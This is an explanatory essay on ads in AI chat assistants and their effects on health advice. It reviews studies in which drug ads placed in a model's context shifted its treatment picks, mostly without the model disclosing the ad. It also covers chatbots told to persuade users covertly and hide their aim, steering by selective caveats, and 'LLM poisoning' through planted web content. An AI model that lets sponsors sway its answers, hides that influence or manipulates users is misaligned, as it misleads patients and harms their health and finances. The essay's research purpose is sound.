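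Alpert, Sood and their co-authors defend the ads in the USC Schaeffer Center's *Assessing the Case Against Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (2025). They concede that advertising leads to some overuse, but argue that doctors and insurers curb it and that evidence of widespread harm to patients is limited. They add that visits prompted by ads often turn up unrelated health problems. *Health Care Ramifications of Pervasive Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2026), a review by Kravitz, who led the trial with actors, is less favourable. It concludes that ads increase requests, prescribing and spending, and that the limited data show mixed effects on the quality of prescribing.

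Limited evidence of harm is only modestly reassuring. Statins and the common antidepressants had been in use for years before these studies, so doctors knew their main risks. A new drug's dangers may emerge only after millions of people have taken it, as happened with Vioxx. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* attributes some of Vioxx's use to advertising. An average across well-understood drugs will miss the rare campaign that causes serious harm.

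### What carries over to a conversation about symptoms

Disease-awareness campaigns are the ads ChatGPT accepts that most resemble what these researchers studied. Because they name no drug, they should prompt patients to make general requests, which led to the better results in the trial. If the man with heartburn responds to a reflux campaign by making an appointment, the doctor can ask about his swallowing and arrange an examination. The doctor can also correct him if the campaign has misled him about the cause.

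However, the benefit may be smaller in an assistant than on television. A commercial reaches people who weren't thinking about their health, and much of its value comes from telling them that their problem has a name and a treatment. Someone who describes heartburn to an assistant is already looking for help, and a good answer will explain reflux and say when to see a doctor. The ad then adds little except for people who are still undecided, though the Pew survey suggests there are many of them.

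The size of the television effects can't be applied to chat ads. Those estimates describe changes in the number of commercials that whole regions saw over months or years. A chat ad appears once, beneath an answer about the reader's own symptoms, when that person may be minutes from a decision. A single chat ad probably has more influence than a single commercial, but none of these studies can be used to estimate how much more.

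The timing of an ad also creates a risk of delayed diagnosis, which the television studies didn't measure. They counted prescriptions, revenue and days off work. The omission was reasonable for prescription drugs, because nobody can act on the ad without seeing a prescriber. But a supplement ad can delay that visit, because the buyer may wait to see whether the product works. People evidently tried tegaserod and stopped when it didn't help. The lost time was probably a nuisance for most of them, but a similar delay could matter a great deal for the man with food sticking in his gullet.

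Most of the arguments for drug ads also depend on a doctor being involved. Viewers who asked about an expensive brand sometimes got a cheaper generic because a doctor chose it. Even in the trial's worst result, doctors prescribed nothing in 45% of the visits where an actor portraying adjustment disorder asked for Paxil. A company selling supplements online has no one to suggest a different product and no reason to turn away a customer who needs an examination. Insurers also block some unnecessary prescriptions, but they rarely have a say in what people buy for themselves.

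American law relies on the doctor in a similar way. In most states, drug companies have some protection from lawsuits by patients because a doctor, the "learned intermediary", stands between the company and the patient. *Regulating Direct‐to‐Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising in the United States* (2026) argues that states should reconsider this protection now that companies advertise to patients so heavily. Non-prescription medicines have no such intermediary, yet their ads face lighter rules, which a 1986 Cato Institute article called "somewhat paradoxical". Even a safe product can do harm if someone takes it instead of getting a diagnosis.

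Patel and colleagues' explanation for their finding might apply to ChatGPT, although the finding itself doesn't apply directly because ChatGPT doesn't accept ads for drug brands. If companies advertise most heavily the products doctors wouldn't recommend unprompted, the problem could be worse for supplements, because their sellers can't count on prescriptions and depend on persuading the buyer.

An assistant could take over part of the doctor's role. It can tell the man that an ordinary antacid is cheaper than the supplement in the ad, and that neither replaces having his gullet examined. But it can't examine him or stop the sale, and its advice is a useful check on the ad only if the ad doesn't influence the advice.

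## Whether an advertisement changes the assistant's answer

When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, it wrote, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you," and added that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. This promise of answer independence can mean several things, some of which are much easier to test than others.

### Three versions of the promise

A company that promises answer independence might be promising any of the following:

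- *Separation*: the model never receives the ad, so the ad can't affect what it writes.
- *Resistance*: the model receives the ad but recommends what it would have recommended anyway.
- *Revenue neutrality*: the company doesn't let advertising income influence how it trains the model or designs the product.

A company could keep its promise to separate ads from answers and still break its promise not to let ad revenue shape those answers. Suppose it noticed that longer conversations carry more ads, and trained its model to end every answer with another question. The model would still write the same answer whichever ad appeared below it. Comparing answers shown with different ads, or with none, wouldn't reveal this influence, because the retrained model writes all of them.

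On its help page, OpenAI promises revenue neutrality as well as separation. It says that it doesn't optimise for time spent and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Its promise about resistance is narrower. When someone shares an ad with ChatGPT to ask about it, OpenAI says only that advertisers don't influence the response. The ad's wording could still sway the model without the advertiser doing anything more.

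*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares other companies' public statements. Anthropic says that advertisers won't influence Claude's responses and that Claude won't include product placements nobody asked for. Meta doesn't disclose in its official sources whether companies can pay for a place in Meta AI's answers or for a higher ranking there.

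Some researchers are working on systems that don't separate the answer from the ad. In the design tested in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), the winning advertiser's text goes into the model's instructions. These tell the model to answer in exactly three sentences, name the advertiser once, and connect the answer and the ad "very naturally", so a model that kept the ad out of its answer would be failing at its task.

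### What happens when a model receives a drug ad

The best evidence on resistance to ads comes from *Ad-verse Effects*, by Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 11 November 2026). The researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by physicians. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), each model received a case either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The patient's details and the treatment choices stayed the same, so any consistent difference between the answers must have come from the ad.

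In the main experiment, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's account of the study, the ad described its product but didn't ask the model to recommend it.

The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses, compared with 35% when there was no ad. Without the ad, they chose one of the other three drugs in 65 of every 100 responses, and the ad switched about 13 of those, or one in five, to the advertised drug.

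The researchers analysed 258,559 responses, an average of about 650 for each pairing of a model with a case. Repeating a case so often measures precisely how a model handles that case. But it can't show how the model would handle a condition that isn't among the 33, so the study is smaller than the number of responses suggests.

In four instances, a model went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time. Two of these involved dapagliflozin for heart failure, each in a different model. A complete reversal may show that the model's original preference was weak. Guidelines recommend both dapagliflozin and a close relative, empagliflozin, for heart failure. A model that slightly prefers one of two such drugs may name it every time, and a small influence is then enough to make it name the other every time. Complete reversals were also rare, with four among up to 396 pairings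 of 12 models and 33 cases.

The ads didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or for drugs that were plainly worse than the alternatives. This is reassuring for ChatGPT, which carries supplement ads but not the drug-brand ads that worked in the experiment. But ChatGPT also carries ads for hospitals and medical tests, and a patient choosing among those often has several reasonable options. The study didn't test whether an ad can influence that choice, though the drug results suggest it could.

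### Differences between the models

The average conceals large differences between companies, which Jeannot sets out.

| Models | Change in how often the model chose the advertised drug |
| --- | --- |
| Google's three Gemini models | More than 20 percentage points |
| OpenAI's models | 3 to 18 points, depending on the model |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | No clear effect |

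The ranking covers the versions available in February 2026 and may not hold for the models people use now. Still, a model can read a drug ad and make much the same choices as it would without the ad, at least in a short test. OpenAI's models differed from one another, so a company that replaces one model with another could unintentionally make its assistant more or less susceptible to ads.

The researchers also asked for some answers in free text, to see whether the models would disclose the ad. Only 29.9% of these answers mentioned it, with rates from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' expressed confidence didn't change either, so someone reading only the answer would usually have had no sign of the ad.

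Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% in the other responses. Some of the repetition is probably copying, but a model that chose the drug on its merits would also make some of the same claims, such as fewer hospital admissions. A fairer comparison would be with responses that chose the same drug without having seen the ad.

Users may be able to undo some of this influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, also with 12 models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens, or roughly two dozen words, to the user's message removed the effect on every model, though this remedy doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products. The request is easy to add, but people have to suspect a sponsored recommendation before they think of using it.

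The conversations in the Lancet experiment were also simpler than real ones, each containing a single ad and a single question. The experiment didn't test specialised medical tools or examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, costs or anyone's health.

### How an acceptable answer can be tilted

In most cases where the ad changed the model's choice, both the old and the new choice were clinically appropriate. Omar told Shryock that this influence "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations". Evaluators could miss it because they normally check each recommendation separately against the guidelines, and a guideline often allows several treatments.

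Suppose 1,000 patients describe the same condition, four drugs are all acceptable, and the model behaves like the average one in the study. It recommends drug A to 350 patients without an ad and to 476 with an ad for drug A, an increase of 126. An evaluator who checks each answer against the guidelines will pass all 1,000 in both cases, so detecting the ad's effect requires comparing the two sets of answers.

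When guidelines allow several drugs, doctors are supposed to choose based on facts about the patient, such as other illnesses, which side effects would be hardest to live with, and what the patient can afford. If an ad determines the choice instead, the patient may get a drug that is medically acceptable but costs much more or is harder to take. The ads seem to have had the most influence where the medical reasons for preferring one drug were weakest, which fits the result for inferior drugs.

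The same thing could happen with the heartburn patient from earlier sections. Several local hospitals could examine his gullet, so an assistant that names the hospital that advertises has given him sound medical advice, but it may also have sent him to the one with the longest wait or the highest bill.

### How an ad could reach ChatGPT's model

In the Lancet experiment, the researchers gave the models the ad, which OpenAI says it doesn't do by default, so the experiment doesn't show that ads change ChatGPT's answers. It is better understood as an argument for keeping ads separate from the model, because it shows what several of OpenAI's own models would be likely to do otherwise.

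The "Ask ChatGPT" option is an exception, however. Once a user selects it, every later question comes after marketing text, much as in the experiment. If the man shares a hospital's ad and asks whether the hospital treats reflux, he'll expect an answer about that hospital. If he then asks where to go for an examination, he'll probably expect a comparison that includes other providers, but the hospital's ad is still in the conversation.

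A conversation about an ad could also affect later conversations. OpenAI says that if the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, these can include conversations about a shared ad. Merely seeing, clicking or hiding an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. For example, the man could ask about a supplement ad on Monday and get advice about heartburn on Friday that draws on Monday's chat. OpenAI could reduce this risk by leaving conversations about shared ads out of the chat history the model uses.

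An ad can also affect the answer by changing what the user asks. Suppose the man reads an ad for ginger capsules beneath one answer and types, "Would ginger help?" The next answer will be about ginger, though he might otherwise have asked about seeing a doctor. This doesn't break the promise of separation, which concerns how the model responds to a given message, because the ad changed the message itself. OpenAI can prevent this only by not showing the ad. A good assistant would answer the question about ginger and then return to his swallowing problem.

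An advertiser's claims can also reach the answer through web search. When an assistant searches the web, it may find the advertiser's own site, an article the advertiser sponsored, or a review by someone who earns a commission on sales. Any of these can contain the same claims as the ad card. OpenAI's promise concerns the ads it sells, so a supplement seller could influence an answer through its website without OpenAI breaking that promise.

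### Preferring famous brands without any ad

Marketing can also influence models during training. Two weeks before the Lancet study appeared, *Nature Health* published a study by Sato, Ueda and colleagues of how models choose among drug products when there is no ad. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and MedGemma and analysed about 880,000 responses, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by JST, the Japanese science agency that supported the work.

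The researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios, varying details such as the patient's demographic group and economic circumstances. Each scenario named one of 123 combinations of disease and active ingredient. According to *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* (Pace, 2026), the model then had to recommend three FDA-approved products. Because the scenario specified the ingredient, the model was choosing mainly between brand-name and generic versions of the same medicine.

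For each ingredient, a single product received 97.5% of the first choices on average. An even spread would have given each product about 18%, since an average of 5.5 approved products were available. The favoured product was usually a brand-name drug, and it tended to rank highly in Google searches and have its own Wikipedia page. The models tended not to recommend recently approved products or, more surprisingly, the ones that doctors prescribe most. They also recommended some products that were no longer on sale.

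The researchers also simulated the cost of following this advice. In Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, the extra cost is $55.6 million a year in what pharmacies pay for the drugs, or roughly eleven times the original total. That implies an original total of only about $5 million:

$55,600,000 / 11 ≈ $5,100,000

The simulated prescriptions were therefore a very small part of American drug spending, and the ratio is more informative than the dollar figure. Even the ratio probably overstates what would happen in practice, because it is calculated as if patients get exactly the product the model names. American pharmacists can usually supply an equivalent generic when a doctor prescribes a brand.

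Part of the preference for brands also has a fairly innocent explanation, which is how the researchers put the question. A generic usually goes by the name of its ingredient, perhaps with a manufacturer that few patients have heard of. A model that has to name a product may give the brand because that is the only distinctive name available, much as people say "Tylenol" when any paracetamol would do. When the researchers told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat but stayed concentrated on a few products, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of the preference.

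The study found a correlation between the preference and online visibility, but this can't show whether marketing caused the preference. Companies spend heavily to make brands famous, and famous brands get more web pages, which become training material. A brand may also be well known because it was the first of its kind, or because doctors have written about it for thirty years.

Mental health advice may have a similar problem. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the treatments that models recommend, warns that a model can become "an unwitting sales representative" for one manufacturer, whatever the cause. The audit acknowledges that it can't determine what models should recommend, and that nobody has settled who should set the standard.

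Without such a standard, the best available comparison is between answers with and without an ad. But the Nature Health study suggests that answers without ads aren't neutral either. If a model already tends to recommend an expensive brand, an ad for a cheap generic could improve its recommendation. This is probably rare, since companies that sell cheap generics have little profit to spend on advertising.

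### Writing web pages to influence the model

If models favour products with a strong online presence, sellers have a reason to create one deliberately. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, call this "LLM poisoning". A well-funded company or individual could flood the internet with flattering articles, reviews, exaggerated achievements and AI-generated text. A model might then treat the volume as evidence of wide support.

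Crossman and colleagues take their examples from eye medicine. A patient might ask an assistant who the best retinal surgeon in Australia is, or where to have cataract surgery. A search engine would show several websites, and the patient could see that one belonged to a clinic and another to a newspaper. An assistant may combine them into a single recommendation, which makes it harder to judge where each claim came from. Crossman and colleagues also point out that UK rules restrict clinics from claiming to be better than identifiable rivals. A clinic that planted enough praise for itself might get an assistant to make that claim instead.

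Content planted by a seller could influence an assistant's answers in two ways. If it enters the model's training data, it could affect answers for as long as that model is in use, but the seller would probably need a great deal of it and might wait months for a new model. If the assistant finds it through web search, one well-placed page might be enough and could change answers the same day. Influence through search is easier to detect, because the assistant can cite the page and the reader can open it.

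For a seller, planted content has some advantages over an ad card. It needs no approval from OpenAI, carries no "sponsored" label and can appear in conversations where the placement rules prohibit ads. If OpenAI refused to advertise a company's heartburn remedy, the company could instead publish twenty articles about natural remedies for reflux. Those articles could also reach people who use Claude or pay for an ad-free ChatGPT plan.

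Crossman and colleagues make an argument but don't measure how often any of this happens. Sato, Ueda and colleagues found a link between visibility and recommendations that makes the argument more plausible, but most of that visibility built up over years, and a few months of planted articles might not have the same effect. Search engine companies have long fought similar tricks, and AI companies can filter their sources too. Still, planted content probably threatens the independence of medical answers more than ad cards do at present, because nobody controls what is published on the web the way OpenAI controls the ads it sells.

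### What outsiders can verify

A model's resistance to ads is the easiest thing to check, because anyone with access to the model can give it the same case with and without an ad, as in the Lancet study. But the result applies only to the model and kind of ad tested. The consumer product may also behave differently from the model alone, because the company adds its own instructions, memory and search.

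Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's systems, so they can test only indirectly whether ChatGPT's answers are separate from its ads. A match between an ad and an answer doesn't prove that the ad influenced the answer, because the ad may have been chosen to fit the answer. Asking ChatGPT whether it can see an ad isn't much more reliable. In the Lancet study, most of the free-text responses didn't mention an ad that was certainly there.

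A better test would use ChatGPT's own settings. OpenAI says that turning ads off on the Free plan doesn't change how ChatGPT answers. Researchers could set up many similar accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask them all the same series of questions. They should focus on the later answers, because an ad would most likely influence ChatGPT by staying in the text that the model reads before writing its next answer. They would also have to choose questions that can carry ads, such as which home test to buy, because ads may not be allowed in conversations about personal symptoms.

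The number of answers they need depends on the size of the effect. If *p*₁ is the share of answers that recommend a product without ads and *p*₂ the share with them, a standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The factor of 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an effect as large as the Lancet average, from 35% to 47.6%, *n* is about 240. For a rise from 35% to 37%, it is about 9,000. Both figures assume that the answers are independent, so a test that repeats a few questions many times would need more answers.

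A university could therefore rule out a large failure to keep ads separate from answers at modest cost, but it could easily miss a small one. Even a small effect could matter because so many people might be affected. If 10 million people a week asked a question whose answer an ad could change, a shift of two percentage points would change the recommendation for 200,000 of them.

Revenue neutrality is the hardest version to verify, because advertising could shape the model without any particular ad reaching it. The heartburn patient's message about swallowing needs only a short reply. Adding an offer to compare three more remedies would give the ad system more products to match and keep him in the conversation, where each further answer is another place for an ad.

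Advertising could change the assistant's answers without anyone at the company intending it. Product teams commonly try two versions of a feature on different users and keep the one with better results. If those results include advertising revenue, the teams could gradually select for longer and more commercial answers, even if every decision looked harmless. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent rules out using that measure to choose between versions. Its promise to put trust ahead of revenue is broader, but includes nothing specific that outsiders could measure.

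Researchers could compare ChatGPT's answers from before and after February 2026 if they had saved enough of the earlier ones. More frequent product mentions would be a reason for suspicion, especially if they increased faster in subjects that carry ads than in others. But OpenAI changes its models for many reasons, and users who like shopping advice could produce the same trend. To find the cause, someone would need OpenAI's records of what it rewarded in training and which results it used to choose between versions. Outsiders could see those records only if the company opened them to an auditor, or if a court or regulator demanded them.

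## Whether people notice and resist promotion in a conversation

Outsiders can't fully check whether advertising shapes an assistant's answers, so users have to watch for its influence themselves, with labels as their main help. The reasoning behind labels is that people will discount what they know is an ad, as they would a car salesman's opinion of the car.

For an advertising label to work, people have to notice it and then give the message less weight. To do this, they draw on what marketing researchers call *persuasion knowledge*, an understanding of who is trying to influence them, why and how. In experiments with chatbots, people have often failed to notice promotion, and many who had been warned about it still followed it.

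### An early test of ads inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product promotions into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants saw either no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

About half of the people given the link didn't notice it, and hardly anyone clicked it. Most people in the groups with ads noticed brand names, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. They rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but trusted the chatbot less when given a disclosure.

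Only 58 people saw the labelled version, and a small link is easy to miss. ChatGPT's ad card is separate from the answer and is probably easier to recognise.

### The Princeton experiments

Two larger experiments at Princeton University measured what people chose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of nearly 5,500. The software marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books it showed, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

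One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a swipeable row. For one of these groups, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it was instructed to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of those three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and for another, the chatbot was told to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

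The table shows average detection scores. A person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
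| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People picked sponsored books only 4.4 percentage points more often when a chat listed them first than when a search did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be between slightly below zero and about 10 points. Persuasion by the model had a far larger effect, which didn't differ significantly between the five models. A model that can read an ad without changing its recommendation may still promote a product when the company running it tells it to.

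This favours ad cards over in-answer promotion, because with a card the model doesn't have to promote the product in its answer. But the experiments didn't test a card like ChatGPT's. In both groups without persuasion, the promoted books appeared unlabelled among the ordinary results. A labelled card below a finished answer should influence people less than first place in the assistant's own list, but nobody has shown that it does.

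The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which also wasn't statistically significant. The true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, so this result doesn't show that labels have no effect. The comparison is slightly weaker than the others because the labelled group took part in a second experiment, about two weeks after the unlabelled group. More than half of the people who knew that the chatbot would promote certain books still chose one of them.

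When there was persuasion but no label, only 22% of people reported any bias. Those who did usually named the right books, so the difficulty was noticing the bias at all. The labelled group's score of 35.1% may understate how many people saw the labels, because some may not have counted an openly sponsored book as a sign of bias.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels all along. Participants in that group seem to have learned something from the explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

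However, the product was a book. A reader who ends up with a different novel loses little and may enjoy it, so a "Sponsored" label gives them little reason to reject the suggestion. Someone choosing a treatment has more at stake, which could make them warier of a sponsored suggestion or more dependent on whoever seems to know the answer.

### Steering by caution

The models almost always praised the sponsored books, so praise couldn't explain why some people followed the advice and others didn't. The strongest predictor was how often the model attached caveats to the other books. The second strongest was describing those books in a dull, unappealing way. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't dictate when the models used each technique.

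In a medical conversation, the same technique would be very hard to spot because caveats about medicines are usually true. An assistant promoting a heartburn supplement could mention that calcium antacids may cause constipation and leave out the supplement's side effects, all without saying anything false.

### What a disclosure has to contain

A label may fail because it adds nothing to what people already know. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. At least 98% of people in every group, labeled or not, knew they were talking to an AI.

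A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points. The disclosure therefore halved the effect, though it isn't clear which part of it caused the reduction.

Participants in the Princeton study also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products, but this made much less difference. One possible reason is that the warning revealed no instruction to conceal anything. Another is that a hidden political motive is a reason to doubt an argument, whereas a sponsored novel may still be good. A "Sponsored" label might therefore help patients more than it helped the readers, since a seller's motive is a good reason to doubt a health claim.

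People can also trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The chatbot took their side, and some people saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot. It didn't significantly change how sure they were that they were right or how willing they were to make amends, although the study couldn't rule out a small effect.

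Like flattery, a health ad can tell people what they hope to hear. A supplement ad that describes heartburn as an everyday nuisance is reassuring to someone worried about it, and may still be reassuring when it is labeled "Sponsored".

A labelled ad at the end of an answer may still be effective. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of answers that differed only in where an ad appeared. When the ad had a label, people preferred it after the answer and thought they would be most likely to click on it there. When it had no label, they preferred it late in the answer itself. These were stated preferences between positions, so they don't show how many people would click. But ChatGPT's arrangement may suit advertisers as well as users.

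### Choosing between supplements

Models seem to be less persuasive about health products than about some other things. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the health studies, people chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One was more effective but had a higher risk of side effects, and the other was milder.

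Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one of two supplements. It was either instructed to use manipulative tactics or given only the goal of persuading people. A comparison group read cards with reviews that favoured one supplement. With the manipulative instructions, the model changed more people's minds than the cards did. With only the goal, it was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither version significantly changed how many people gave up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement. The model had a clearer advantage in finance and public policy.

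This is only mildly reassuring. The cards were one-sided too, so the studies compared two kinds of promotion and can't show how either compares with no promotion. And if a few fixed texts can promote a supplement about as well as a conversation can, then stopping the model from doing the promotion itself may protect people less in health advertising than the Princeton results suggest.

### Advice that leans one way in a hospital

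Unlike these studies, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed people into their consultations with doctors, in an experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. The chatbot's advice leaned consistently in one direction, though it was unrelated to advertising, and the researchers could track people's treatment.

The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the experiment to an exposed group. Half of the patients who booked online with exposed doctors, also chosen at random, received a link to a medical chatbot before their visit. The analysis covers 11,666 visits to exposed doctors and 6,010 to the others, whose patients never got the link. Comparing patients without a link across the two groups of doctors showed that the chatbot hadn't changed how exposed doctors treated their other patients.

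The chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. It also usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11% of their messages, while the chatbot brought them up in 59% of its replies.

Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had a link, so the table shows both the effect of offering the chatbot and the estimated effect of using it, in percentage points.

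| Outcome of the visit | Effect of the offer | Effect of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |

The second column assumes that the link made no difference to people who ignored it. On that assumption, the effect on prescriptions is 4.6 / 0.171, or about 27 points. Overall, 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% involved a test.

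So doctors changed care in the direction of the advice. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, while those who stressed their own authority changed much less. As in the trial with actors who asked for antidepressants, doctors can let an outside influence affect care as well as stop it.

Patients offered the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though only 13% of patients answered the survey. Doctors also reported that these patients complied less, but found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. In the months after the experiment, these patients still had slightly more tests, but the fall in prescriptions faded.

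Chen and colleagues randomised access to the chatbot but not the direction of its advice, so some of the effect could have come from patients arriving better prepared, whatever the chatbot advised. But preparation alone doesn't easily explain why prescriptions fell while tests rose. It is also unclear whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so the drop probably included some unnecessary prescriptions, but it may also have included some that patients needed.

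When Chen and colleagues gave the same patients' opening messages to six widely used models, all six recommended tests without caution in at least 92% of mentions. The researchers attribute this lean partly to developers' fear of legal liability. A commercial motive could also produce it, and patients would have no easy way to tell which was responsible.

That matters for ad cards, because ChatGPT accepts ads for medical tests. A test ad will often appear beneath an answer that favours testing, and the reader may take the match as confirmation. The man with heartburn might read advice to have his gullet examined and then see an ad for a home food-intolerance kit, which can't detect a narrowed gullet.

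### What makes a person vulnerable

In this setting, *vulnerability* is a state in which someone is more likely than usual to act on a promotion and less able to judge it. It can be temporary, and it can affect people who are normally careful shoppers. At least four things contribute to it:

- *Fear* makes a reassuring explanation attractive, even when it's wrong.
- *Pain* makes quick relief worth more than finding the cause.
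- *Urgency* leaves less time to compare products or ask someone else.
- *Trust in the assistant* may carry over to whatever appears beside its answer.

These expectations are reasonable but largely untested. None of the experiments on promotion recruited people because they were frightened or in pain. Fear can also help, since a frightened person may see a doctor sooner.

*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) describes a fictional user who tells ChatGPT about low motivation, worthlessness and despair, and receives replies with increasingly troubling promotions. The first reply ends with a banner for Serta mattresses. In the others, the model itself recommends a "refreshing Pepsi", then the antidepressant Lexapro, and finally Grey Goose vodka for a quick boost. In a further example, the model remembers that Pepsi is the user's favourite soft drink.

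Erickson makes clear that these scenarios are speculative. Erickson prompted ChatGPT to produce the replies, months before it carried any ads, and didn't claim that it would produce them unprompted. The scenarios illustrate a possible harm but can't show how likely it is. OpenAI's current rules also bar ads from conversations about mental health.

The Lexapro scenario is probably the most useful because the suggestion might be right. The vodka recommendation is so obviously bad that many users would reject it and any reviewer would catch it. But recommending a sensible antidepressant looks like medical advice, so the user has no reason to ask whether someone paid for it. Erickson calls this the "fake friend dilemma," in which the user thinks the assistant is on their side when it is also serving someone else.

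Erickson considers banners much less risky than promotion inside the answer, which fits the Princeton results. The format affects whether people recognise an ad, but the harm also depends on the product. Erickson's banner advertises a mattress. If it advertised a herbal mood remedy, a depressed person might try that instead of getting help, even if the banner were clearly labelled as an ad.

### Could a labelled card delay care?

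Suppose the man with heartburn sees a supplement ad beneath the answer to his first message, before he has mentioned trouble swallowing. He notices the label and understands that the seller paid for the space.

The "Sponsored" label gives him a reason to doubt the seller's claims and may stop him from buying the supplement. If he buys it anyway, the label won't stop him from waiting to see whether it works. He might think it has a fair chance of working and costs little to try. That reasoning is sensible for ordinary heartburn but would be a mistake if food is sticking in his gullet, and the label doesn't help him tell the two apart.

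If he starts a 30-day course and his swallowing trouble becomes more noticeable in the second week, he may want to finish the course before deciding that it has failed. He could then see a doctor three weeks late, even if he recognised the ad as an ad at every stage.

The answer above the card is his main protection. If it tells him plainly to see a doctor soon, he may well ignore the ad. But a delay needs only a small share of people to act differently. As an illustration, suppose that 100,000 people with an alarm symptom see a supplement card, 1% buy the product, and a quarter of the buyers put off a visit to the doctor:

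100,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 250

So 250 people would get care later than they should. If a card with the same label advertised a hospital instead, and the same shares of people responded by going sooner, 250 would get care earlier.

A labelled card could therefore delay care, but nobody knows how often it would. We can't estimate this from these experiments with books, policies and supplements, because nobody in them had a reason to see a doctor urgently.

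### The missing experiment

Research still lacks a randomised experiment in which people discuss symptoms with an assistant and then decide whether and when to get medical help. It should compare at least four versions of the same conversation: no ad, a labelled hospital card, a labelled supplement card, and the supplement promoted inside the answer. The main outcome should be how long people take to see a doctor, because clicks and trust ratings wouldn't show a delay.

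The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 80% of people who see no ad say they would see a doctor within a week, and a supplement card lowers that to 77%. By the formula in the previous section, detecting that drop would take about 2,900 people in each group, or nearly 12,000 across all four groups.

Recruiting that many people is possible. *SymptomAI* (2026) invited American Fitbit users to discuss their symptoms with an AI agent and randomly assigned them to different versions of it. 13,917 people completed at least one conversation, but the researchers could link only 1,228 of them, about 9%, to a self-reported diagnosis. If a similar share reported back on doctor visits, each of the four groups would have about 300 people, enough to detect a change of about 10 percentage points but not one of 3.

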